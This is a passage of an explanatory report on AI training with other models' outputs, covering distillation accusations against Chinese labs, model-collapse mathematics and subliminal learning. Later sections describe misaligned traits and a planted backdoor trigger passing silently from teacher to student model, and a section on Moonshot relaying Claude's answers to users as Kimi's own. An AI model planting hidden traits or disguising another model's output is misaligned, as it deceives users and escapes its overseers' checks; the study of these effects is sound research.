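The least controlled route is the web, where people post text that a model wrote and developers later collect it with everything else. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) puts the training data for Meta's first three Llama models at 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that one Tencent model's weekly usage was 14.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. That is nearly as many tokens as Llama 3's training data contained. However, the figure probably includes what users typed as well as what the model wrote, and most of that text will never reach a public web page.

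Nobody can say exactly how much newly collected web text comes from models, because detecting such text reliably is still an open problem (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*). A developer who never queries a rival's model will therefore probably still train on some of its output.

Developers also have models write training data on purpose. TinyStories, a collection researchers often use, contains 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Language models with fewer than ten million weights can learn from it to write coherent sentences.

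Distillation is a more direct form of the same thing, and much of it is uncontroversial. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls it authorised when done inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.) The brief has no figures for how common authorised distillation is. China's commerce ministry said in July 2026 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and nearly 200 American startups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The request shows that the startups use these models, but not that they train on the models' outputs.

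A model can also influence a student without writing any of its training text. Suppose a developer has the student answer a history question ten times, asks a stronger model to grade the answers, and trains the student to write more like the highest-graded ones. If the grader has the wrong year for a treaty, it will give high grades to answers with that year, and the student will learn the mistake. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes the general danger that model outputs can return as labels in later datasets and amplify the distortions that produced them.

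Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the best figures for grading and similar work. The company attributed more than three million exchanges with Claude (each one request and its reply) over ten days in June 2026 to the Chinese developer Zhipu. Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning text it had already taken from Claude. It also used Claude to judge other models' answers and to score and filter training data.

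### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, says Zhipu did this without permission. It had published its first detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on February 23, the day the Forum's brief appeared. In it, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the laboratories had mostly gone through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns and raised the number of Chinese laboratories it accused to seven.

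| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
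| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The September periods differ too much to rank the laboratories from the table. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and a count of its own requests would miss those.

Anthropic said it had identified the first three laboratories through internet addresses, the infrastructure they used and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said other companies had, in some cases, seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the switch alone is weak evidence, but the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans. Outsiders can't check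 most of this because Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the underlying records.

None of the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba, which Anthropic first accused in June, did not reply to Global Times before its deadline. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, the former dean of a SenseTime research institute. He called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic also accused SenseTime three months later.

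The American government joined in during July, when Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's own model, Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report doesn't support Kratsios's claim about Fable. It describes one attempt to distill Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up, and reports that most of Moonshot's relayed traffic went to the older Opus models.

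On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. It also called distillation a neutral and common technique, which defends the practice more than it denies that it took place. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

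Anthropic's detailed counts make it likely that these laboratories used Claude on a large scale, but they are much weaker evidence of what the laboratories gained. Not every exchange necessarily became a training example, and some exchanges served customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, saving at least some for training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation. Anthropic had said in February that the laboratories' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and used this to argue for keeping advanced chips from them. Because Anthropic was accusing its competitors and proposing a policy that would hold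 them back, the claim needs better support than a count of requests.

### What a student inherits in one step

If a teacher gives the wrong year for a treaty in 30% of its answers, a student trained on many of those answers is penalized least when it also gives the wrong year 30% of the time. If the developer keeps only the teacher's most common answer to each question, this mistake disappears from the training data. But a mistake that the teacher makes 60% of the time becomes the only answer to that question in the data, and the student may then make it every time.

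Published examples of false statements from such chains are easy to find, but it is hard to tell from them whether one model passed an error to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) includes text about church architecture from a series of small models. The first model, trained on real Wikipedia articles, described an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century. The second, trained on the first one's output, placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. These are different errors, so the example doesn't show a particular error passing from one model to the next.

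Style passes from one model to another more visibly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of small models from scratch on TinyStories and on the output of earlier models in the series. A story from the third generation ends with "And they lived happily ever after. The end." The training data contained only children's stories generated by GPT models and by models trained on their output, so the phrasing must have come from those stories.

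A student model trained on a teacher's written reasoning learns how the teacher breaks up a problem as well as what it concludes. Anthropic said that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering, then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. In Anthropic's own research, a model distilled from a leading one could become more capable in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either, though the company gave no numbers for this. Some traits even pass from teacher to student through data that has no visible connection with them.

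A student model learns to refuse requests from its teacher's outputs only if the training data contains refusals. A developer who asks the teacher about programming and mathematics will get few refusals, so the student has little chance to learn when to refuse. Providers also use separate classifiers to block dangerous requests, and a student can't learn those from the teacher's text. In February, Anthropic wrote that models distilled without permission were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, it was saying without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that distilled models learn little, if any, of the source model's safety training. The reasoning is sound for a developer who collects only examples of useful skills, but none of these documents reports a test of a student's refusals.

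A developer can also collect evasive answers deliberately. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

One false fact a student model can learn is that it has the teacher's name. If a few of the collected answers say "I am Claude", they train the student to say the same, and the rest of the data may contain little to contradict them. The developer has to remove those answers or add enough examples with the right name.

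A chatbot may give a rival's name for at least three reasons. Its developer may have trained it on answers taken directly from the rival's model, which is called distillation. The developer may instead have collected web pages on which people had posted the rival's answers. Or the chatbot may be relaying questions to the rival's model, as Anthropic says happened to some users of Kimi and DeepSeek. If the developer has published the model's weights, a tester can rule out relaying by running the model on a separate computer, but this won't show whether the name came from distillation or the web. Asking the model the same question a thousand times would measure how often it gives the wrong name, but not where the name came from.

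### Copied errors and errors from a shared source

The same difficulty arises with any shared mistake, which may come from copying or from web pages that both models read.

A developer who controls the student can test whether an error came from the teacher's answers or from the student's earlier training on web text. The developer trains one copy of the student on the teacher's answers and another on the same number of human answers to the same questions. Suppose the student gave the wrong year 5% of the time before this training. Afterward, the copy trained on human answers gives it 4% of the time, and the copy trained on the teacher's answers gives it 45% of the time. The teacher's answers then account for about 41 percentage points. Without the copy trained on human answers, the developer couldn't tell whether further training of any kind would have brought out an error the student had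 already learned from the web.

An advantage of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments is that each model started with random weights, so whatever it learned came from the data they gave it. Shumailov and colleagues started from OPT-125m, a small model that Meta had already trained on a large body of text, so some of the false statements about churches could have come from that earlier training.

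Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so they have to look for mistakes it is unlikely to have learned from web pages. An odd slip in a long calculation, repeated digit for digit, is much better evidence of copying than a popular misconception, for the same reason that the name Bredolab on Panda's harmless file was revealing. Dates can also rule out a teacher, because a student can't have learned an error from a model that came out after the student's developer had finished collecting data. But even an unmistakable copy could have reached the student through a public web page, without the developer ever contacting the teacher's provider.

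Account records don't have this weakness, because they show who sent requests, not just which models resemble each other. To establish what a student model inherited, an investigator would need both the provider's records and the student's training data, and the accused laboratories hold the training data.

### Refitting a model to its own output

Distillation usually takes one step, but training on web text can create a longer chain, in which one model's output enters the next model's training data and that model's output enters the data of a third. Shumailov and colleagues named the resulting damage model collapse and traced it to three kinds of error: each generation trains on only a finite sample, the model may be too simple for the data, and training finds imperfect weights even when better ones exist.

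The effect of finite samples is easiest to see with a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which has only two quantities to estimate, the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose the heights in a population have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100. A researcher measures *M* people, fits a bell curve to their heights, draws *M* new heights from that curve, discards the old ones and fits another curve to the new ones.

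The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean is always at least as close to the sampled heights, taken together, as the true mean is, so the estimate comes out slightly too small. On average it is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/*M*. Each new generation shrinks it again, so after *t* generations

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/*M*)ᵗ

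With *M* = 100 and *t* = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, so about 37% of the original variance remains on average. With 10,000 heights per generation, 99% would remain.

The center of the curve also drifts as the curve narrows. The mean's expected squared error grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks. After 100 generations of 100 heights each, that squared error is about 63 cm², so the mean is typically about 8 cm from its correct value.

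The 37% is an average, pulled up by a few series with a large variance, and a typical series keeps only about 13%. This difference between the average and a typical series also explains why the variance in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem goes to zero with probability one, even though the expected variance doesn't shrink. The theorem uses a corrected estimate of the variance, which divides by *M* − 1 and is right on average. If a number is equally likely to fall by half or rise by half at each step, its average never changes, but one fall and one rise leave it at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of where it began. With the corrected estimate and 100 heights per generation, a typical series keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows several simulated series with that sample size, for bell curves and for coin tosses.

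Facts in text behave more like coin tosses, or any other choice among a fixed set of outcomes. An outcome missing from one generation's sample can never return. If something occurs once in 1,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. Eventually only one outcome is left, and Shumailov and colleagues show that each outcome's chance of being the last one equals its original probability. So if the first model gives a false answer 5% of the time, that answer has a 95% chance of dying out and a 5% chance of becoming the only one. Repetition on its own doesn't favour errors, but it tends to eliminate minority answers, and one of those may be right.

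Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned the language model OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens, they had the model write the next 64, then trained the next model on the results. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points in later models. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance got only slightly worse.

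The models that kept 10% of the original data also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers also generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and would drop unusual wording even if the model were perfect. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that quality fell faster when they made a model favour its most likely tokens more strongly. Some of the loss in the 2024 experiment therefore probably came from beam search rather than from repeated training.

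### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected to the assumption that each generation's training data replaces the previous generation's. Old pages stay on the web when a new model comes out, so the researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it.

They worked out the difference for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each model labels the inputs with its own predictions plus some random noise, and the next model trains on those labels. If every generation's data replaces the last, the noise adds up at full strength and the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, *n*. If the data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the total. Its noise then contributes 1/*i*² to the squared error, and

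error after *n* generations = first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. They also considered an intermediate case, in which the newest model generates a dataset as large as the accumulated one but the old data is still discarded.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
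| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 1.64 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. The middle column shows that more data helps, but that the error stays bounded only if the old data is kept.

Their language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, behaved much as the calculation predicts. Trained on TinyStories, they got worse with every generation when new data replaced the old, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the data accumulated. Growing the replaced dataset slowed the decline but did not stop it, so the amount of data alone does not explain why the models with accumulated data avoided it. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules also held steady over eight generations of accumulation.

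Images of faces were a partial exception, because the error rose even when the data accumulated, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce details like glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with another kind of model and far fewer images, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

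Whether the faces count as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as an error that grows without limit. Shumailov and colleagues count the loss of rare cases as early collapse, which would include a model that no longer produces faces with glasses. *Position* (2025) examined 28 prominent papers and found at least eight definitions, some of them in conflict. Much of the dispute is therefore about terminology. In their 2024 papers, both groups agree that discarding the original data does serious harm and that keeping some of it helps a lot.

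They disagree about which case resembles the real world. Accumulation seems to describe the web better, but a developer with a fixed budget can't train on everything ever collected. If the developer draws a fixed-size sample from a growing pool, the original human text makes up less of the sample each time. The question then is how much human text the sample needs to keep models from degrading.

Later mathematical work has mostly supported accumulation, with conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the earlier regression result, which covered only the average error, by showing that with probability one the error grows without limit under replacement and accumulation prevents this. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation also works for a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, even as the proportion of real data approaches zero, provided each generation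 has enough samples. It also constructs artificial models that learn correctly from real data but collapse arbitrarily quickly once synthetic data is added. Accumulation therefore does not protect every kind of model, and nobody has proved whether it protects large language models.

Turgeman and Tirer studied the bell curve with more realistic data. In every round, some new samples come from the true distribution and the rest from the current model, and the researcher can't tell them apart. If the original data stays in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/*m* of the true value, where *m* is the number of original samples. With 100 original heights, the expected variance stays at or above 98% of the true value, even if every later height is synthetic. The mean stays within about 1.4 cm of the truth on average, compared with 8 cm after 100 rounds of replacement.

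Without new real data, though, the errors in the first 100 heights never go away. Turgeman and Tirer prove that any fixed share of new real data, however small, eventually removes them. Even a shrinking share can be enough. If all batches are the same size, a share proportional to 1/log *t* works, but one proportional to 1/*t* shrinks too fast.

Learning from a mix of real and synthetic data can take a very long time. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls about as fast as it would with real data alone, so doubling the number of rounds halves it. At 90% synthetic, the number of rounds must increase about 32-fold to halve the error. An experiment with a small image generator gave results consistent with the theory. The proof shows that a little synthetic data need not ruin a model, but when most of the data is synthetic, the model would learn much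 faster if its developer could identify and remove most of the synthetic part.

The source of the synthetic data matters as well as the amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs. A model collapses if a chain of training links connects it to an unstable model, one that gets no information from a stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its teacher is stable. This fits the success of ordinary distillation, in which a student learns from a fixed teacher that has learned from a lot of human text.

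Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, review much of the earlier work but don't settle the dispute. They write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that a collapsed model can hardly ever recover. They also recommend adding data instead of replacing it, and suggest that synthetic data can safely make up 60% to 90% of the total for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These limits look like rules of thumb. Turgeman and Tirer's proof suggests that, at least for a bell curve, no fixed percentage separates safety from collapse, and new real data can repair earlier damage.

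The language experiments also used small models. The largest in the two 2024 papers had about 125 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of commercial ones. The "real" data that Gerstgrasser and colleagues preserved was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The researchers measured how well later models matched those stories, and a model can match them perfectly while repeating every mistake in them. If 5% of the pages in an original collection give the wrong year for a treaty, accumulation preserves the wrong year along with the right one.

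## How hidden traits and backdoors pass from teacher to student

A developer who checked every answer in the training data could find and remove a wrong year for a treaty. Checking helps much less against subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from data that show no sign of it. In the best-known experiment, a model trained only on lists of numbers began to name the owl as its favourite animal, because the model that wrote the lists had been told to love owls.

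### From number sequences to a favourite animal

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published that experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, and several teams have repeated it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. To make a teacher, they gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) saying that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. They then had the teacher continue short sequences of three-digit numbers and filtered out any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, until they had 10,000 usable replies.

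The student began as a fresh copy of the same model. The researchers fine-tuned it on the number sequences, without the instructions about cats, and then asked it about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each. The model named the cat in 9.5% of its answers before training and 39.0% afterwards. With other teachers, the rate rose from 1.3% to 21.4% for owls and from 8.9% to 50.4% for wolves, but there was no effect for dolphins. These are the best results from several training set-ups. Feng, Springer and colleagues later reached 87% for cats with 25,800 sequences and different settings (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026).

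The student probably learns from the order of the teacher's numbers, rather than learning that certain numbers stand for owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the effect, even though the student still sees the same numbers.

Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran their own version with a smaller model and classified about 30% of the student's valid answers as misaligned.

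Sometimes the student picks up the topic of its teacher's opinion but little of whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) instructed some teachers to love cats and others to hate them. When asked what animal they loved, students of cat-hating teachers named the cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude mattered far more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time after a loving teacher and 3% after a hating one. Someone trying to pass on a precise opinion this way therefore could not rely on the student adopting the intended side.

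### The need for a shared base model

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same base model (the same trained weights). In Cloud and colleagues' tests, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model (recounted in Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, *Beyond Owls*, 2026).

Later experiments have found a little transfer between different base models. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training, but did so in a few percent of its answers afterward. A Qwen student trained with the same data and settings named it in 57% to 80%. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that planted quirks, such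 as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, passed through ordinary chat answers. The transfer was much weaker to a student that had a different base model and was also much smaller.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared start matters. The version for squared error is short. Both models start from weights θ₀, and the teacher's weights are θ₀ + *d* after it acquires its trait. A model with weights θ produces outputs *f*(θ) on the training inputs. *J* is the derivative of *f* at θ₀, a table of how much a slight increase in each weight changes each output. If *d* is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's initial outputs by about *Jd*.

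The student trains to reduce the squared error

½‖*f*(θ) − *f*(θ₀ + *d*)‖²

At θ₀, the gradient of this error, which points in the direction that increases it fastest, is

*J*ᵀ(*f*(θ₀) − *f*(θ₀ + *d*)) ≈ −*J*ᵀ*Jd*

Training moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. The student's first step is therefore

*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

and its product with the teacher's change is

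*d* · *s* = η*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. This holds for any training inputs, including number sequences unrelated to the trait.

Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. The student is trained to copy the teacher's output, 3*a* + *b*. Its preference for cats is 2*b* − *a*, which plays no part in its training. One training step towards liking cats changes the teacher's *a* by −0.1 and its *b* by 0.2, which raises its preference for cats by 0.5 and lowers its output by 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's first step changes its *a* by −0.03 and its *b* by −0.01. Its output now equals the teacher's, and its preference for cats has risen by 0.01.

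That is only 2% of the teacher's change, because one output reveals little about two weights. If the student also had to match a second output that combined *a* and *b* in different proportions, it could recover both weights and the whole trait.

The result depends on *J* being the same for both models. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher, its first step uses its own derivatives and a gap between the two models' outputs that has little to do with *d*. The product is then no longer a square and can be negative. If the two models have different designs, their weights don't correspond, so there is no product to calculate.

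Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image network, and Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and has three extra outputs that its training ignores. A student with the same random starting weights as the teacher learns to match only those extra outputs, on images of pure noise. The student can then recognise digits, although its training included no digit images or labels.

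### What the theorem leaves out

An effect that is never negative can still be zero. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and had the student copy only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. Although every student shared its teacher's starting weights, the result depended on the type of network. Students with a narrow, simple design confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as their teachers did. In two convolutional networks, a design common for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. The extra training of those teachers had hardly any effect on the digit outputs their students copied.

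The theorem also covers only the first step. Every later step starts from new weights with new derivatives, and nothing guarantees that it still points along *d*. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines these later steps. When Zhang and Chen let the digit teacher move further from the shared start, its student at first improved because there was more to copy. Beyond a certain distance the student got worse, probably because *Jd* no longer approximated the difference between the two models.

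A student's first step can weaken a particular trait even when it goes in roughly the same direction as the teacher's change. If long and varied training had raised both of the teacher's weights in the example by 0.1, its liking for cats would have risen by 0.1. The student's first step would then be 0.12 for *a* and 0.04 for *b*. That step has a positive product with the teacher's change, but it would lower the student's liking for cats by 0.04. The trait is guaranteed not to fall only if the teacher's change came from one small step aimed at that trait, as in the idealised case that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses.

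The same argument works for the −log *p* penalty if the student language model is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every token. If it is trained only on tokens sampled from the teacher, its first step is still right on average, but the sampling adds noise, so each example is a poor guide. That fits the observation in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that demonstrations of the effect usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

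The biggest omission is that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the cat experiment itself. The teacher in that experiment has exactly the student's starting weights and differs only in its system prompt, so *d* is zero.

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference in activations between a prompt about loving cats and a neutral prompt. This difference is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. When they added the vector to a teacher without the cat prompt, the numbers it wrote still gave students a liking for cats. Removing the vector from a prompted teacher eliminated nearly all of the effect. Adding a fixed vector is much like changing some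 constants inside the network, so the theorem's reasoning may extend to prompted teachers too.

The students' activations shifted in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. Blank and colleagues also thought they could predict which traits would pass. For four of 16 animals, including rabbits and frogs, the vector didn't make the model prefer the animal, and the students didn't acquire the preference either. But Feng and colleagues later changed the training settings and got preferences for rabbits and frogs to pass strongly in the same model, so a trait that fails in one set-up may still pass in another.

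### Where the signal is and how it builds up

An early explanation was token entanglement, in which making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers, such as 087. Simon Schrodi, Elias Kempf and colleagues tested this by leaving the entangled tokens out of the training data, and Blank and colleagues report that the trait still passed. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergent tokens, the few positions in a reply where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they excluded those positions from training, the effect mostly disappeared.

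Liu and colleagues studied how the signal accumulates in the student. For each reply, they calculated a preference gap, the log of its probability under the trait prompt minus its average log probability under several neutral prompts. If the owl prompt raises the probability of a reply from 5% to 6%, the gap is log(6/5), or about 0.18. Because the teacher generates its replies with the owl prompt, it produces replies with positive gaps more often than a neutral model would. The average gap can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the prompt affects the replies at all. In their account, which they call trait-direction drift, each reply shifts the student slightly towards the trait or away from it, and over many steps the shifts towards it outweigh those away from it.

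Their evidence is weaker than it first appears. At the start of training, the correlation between a reply's gap and its effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27, measured across 1,000 individual replies. After 200 steps it was 0.77 to 0.85, but this was measured across just ten students, each trained on a group of replies with similar gaps. Averaging over a group removes most of the noise, which would raise the correlation even if no effect accumulated during training. A fairer comparison would average the one-step effects over the same ten groups. In a separate test, they sorted replies into six groups and measured the students' behaviour, which showed a clear ordering for Qwen but little for Llama.

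The two explanations are compatible. A token that the teacher would have written with equal probability under any prompt adds nothing to the preference gap, so a few divergent tokens could cause most of the drift. Schrodi and colleagues have the better evidence because they changed the training data and saw the effect go away. Liu and colleagues found correlations, which could reflect something else that high-gap replies have in common.

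### Adapter size and the choice of prompt

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which is much cheaper than adjusting every weight. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. One with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights. LoRA freezes this matrix, *W*₀, and trains a small adapter that adds a correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

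Here *B* has 4,000 rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and 4,000 columns, and α sets the size of the correction. The adapter's rank is *r*. At rank 8, training adjusts only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the original 16 million, so the student can change in far fewer ways.

Nief and colleagues found that intermediate adapter ranks worked best. The preference for cats peaked at 39.0% with rank 8 and fell to 1.2% with rank 256, below the rate before training. The preference for wolves peaked at rank 32 and for owls at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. They concluded that subliminal learning was "a fragile artifact" of the adapter's settings and the prompts.

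The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. Qwen2.5-7B's default system prompt identifies it as Qwen, a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues also tried a prompt that named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, and an empty prompt. The table gives the share of answers at rank 32 that named the wolf.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
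|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

After training with the Qwen prompt, the model named the wolf 12.9% of the time with an empty prompt, only slightly more than the untrained model's 8.9% with its default prompt. Even that small rise may not come from the wolf-loving teacher. The rate stayed between about 11% and 13% at every rank from 2 to 256, so it may just be how often the model names the wolf without a system prompt. Transfer can also fail when the training and test prompts match. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, the rate for cats never rose above 1.3%.

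The researchers also switched the adapter on for some tokens and off for others. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the preference for cats or eagles, while switching it on everywhere else removed the preference. The student had apparently learned to produce the trait when it processed a word that was present throughout its training. When the system prompt was empty, the markers between conversation turns could serve the same function.

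Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, although low-rank adapters need a higher one. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak in transfer at middling ranks, then chose the best learning rate for each rank separately. The peak disappeared, and the lowest ranks passed on the preference most strongly. With 25,800 sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

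Full fine-tuning also worked with enough data. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning and adapters of every rank tested passed on the preference for cats strongly. A preference for dogs needed a million sequences to pass under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset worked less well than using more distinct sequences. After 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences, students with high-rank adapters still showed less of the preference than students that had seen 25,800 sequences twice.

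Feng and colleagues think the trait is a simple change that happens to fit the teacher's numbers well. A student with a large adapter can memorise a small dataset instead, but a smaller adapter or a larger dataset makes memorising harder. If so, penalising large weights should also help the student pick up the trait, and it did. With 10,000 sequences and a rank-128 adapter, the penalty raised the share of answers in which the student named the cat from zero to 78%.

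These figures show what is possible more than what a developer should expect. For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, excluding only students that had stopped writing coherent answers. A developer would normally choose the rate that produces the student best at predicting data held back from training. When the researchers did that, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs passed only weakly at every rank.

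A similar disagreement about the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, has largely been resolved in the same way. Blank and colleagues found that transfer needed an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step separately for each weight. But Nief and colleagues produced transfer with plain gradient descent, as did Feng and colleagues, who used a much higher learning rate and 100,000 different examples.

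Feng and colleagues therefore refute the claim that subliminal learning occurs only with LoRA, at least for animal preferences. They don't answer the objection about prompts, because they trained and tested their students with the same default system prompt. Businesses that build on a model often write their own system prompts, so a trait that depends on the default one might rarely reach their users.

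### Capabilities, a backdoor and cheating at chess

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that a favourite animal is a very simple trait, according to Nature Asia. In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues reported that more complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. They used larger Qwen models, and each student shared a base model with its teacher. The table gives their strongest results for three behaviours.

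| Behaviour | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French after a woman's name | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
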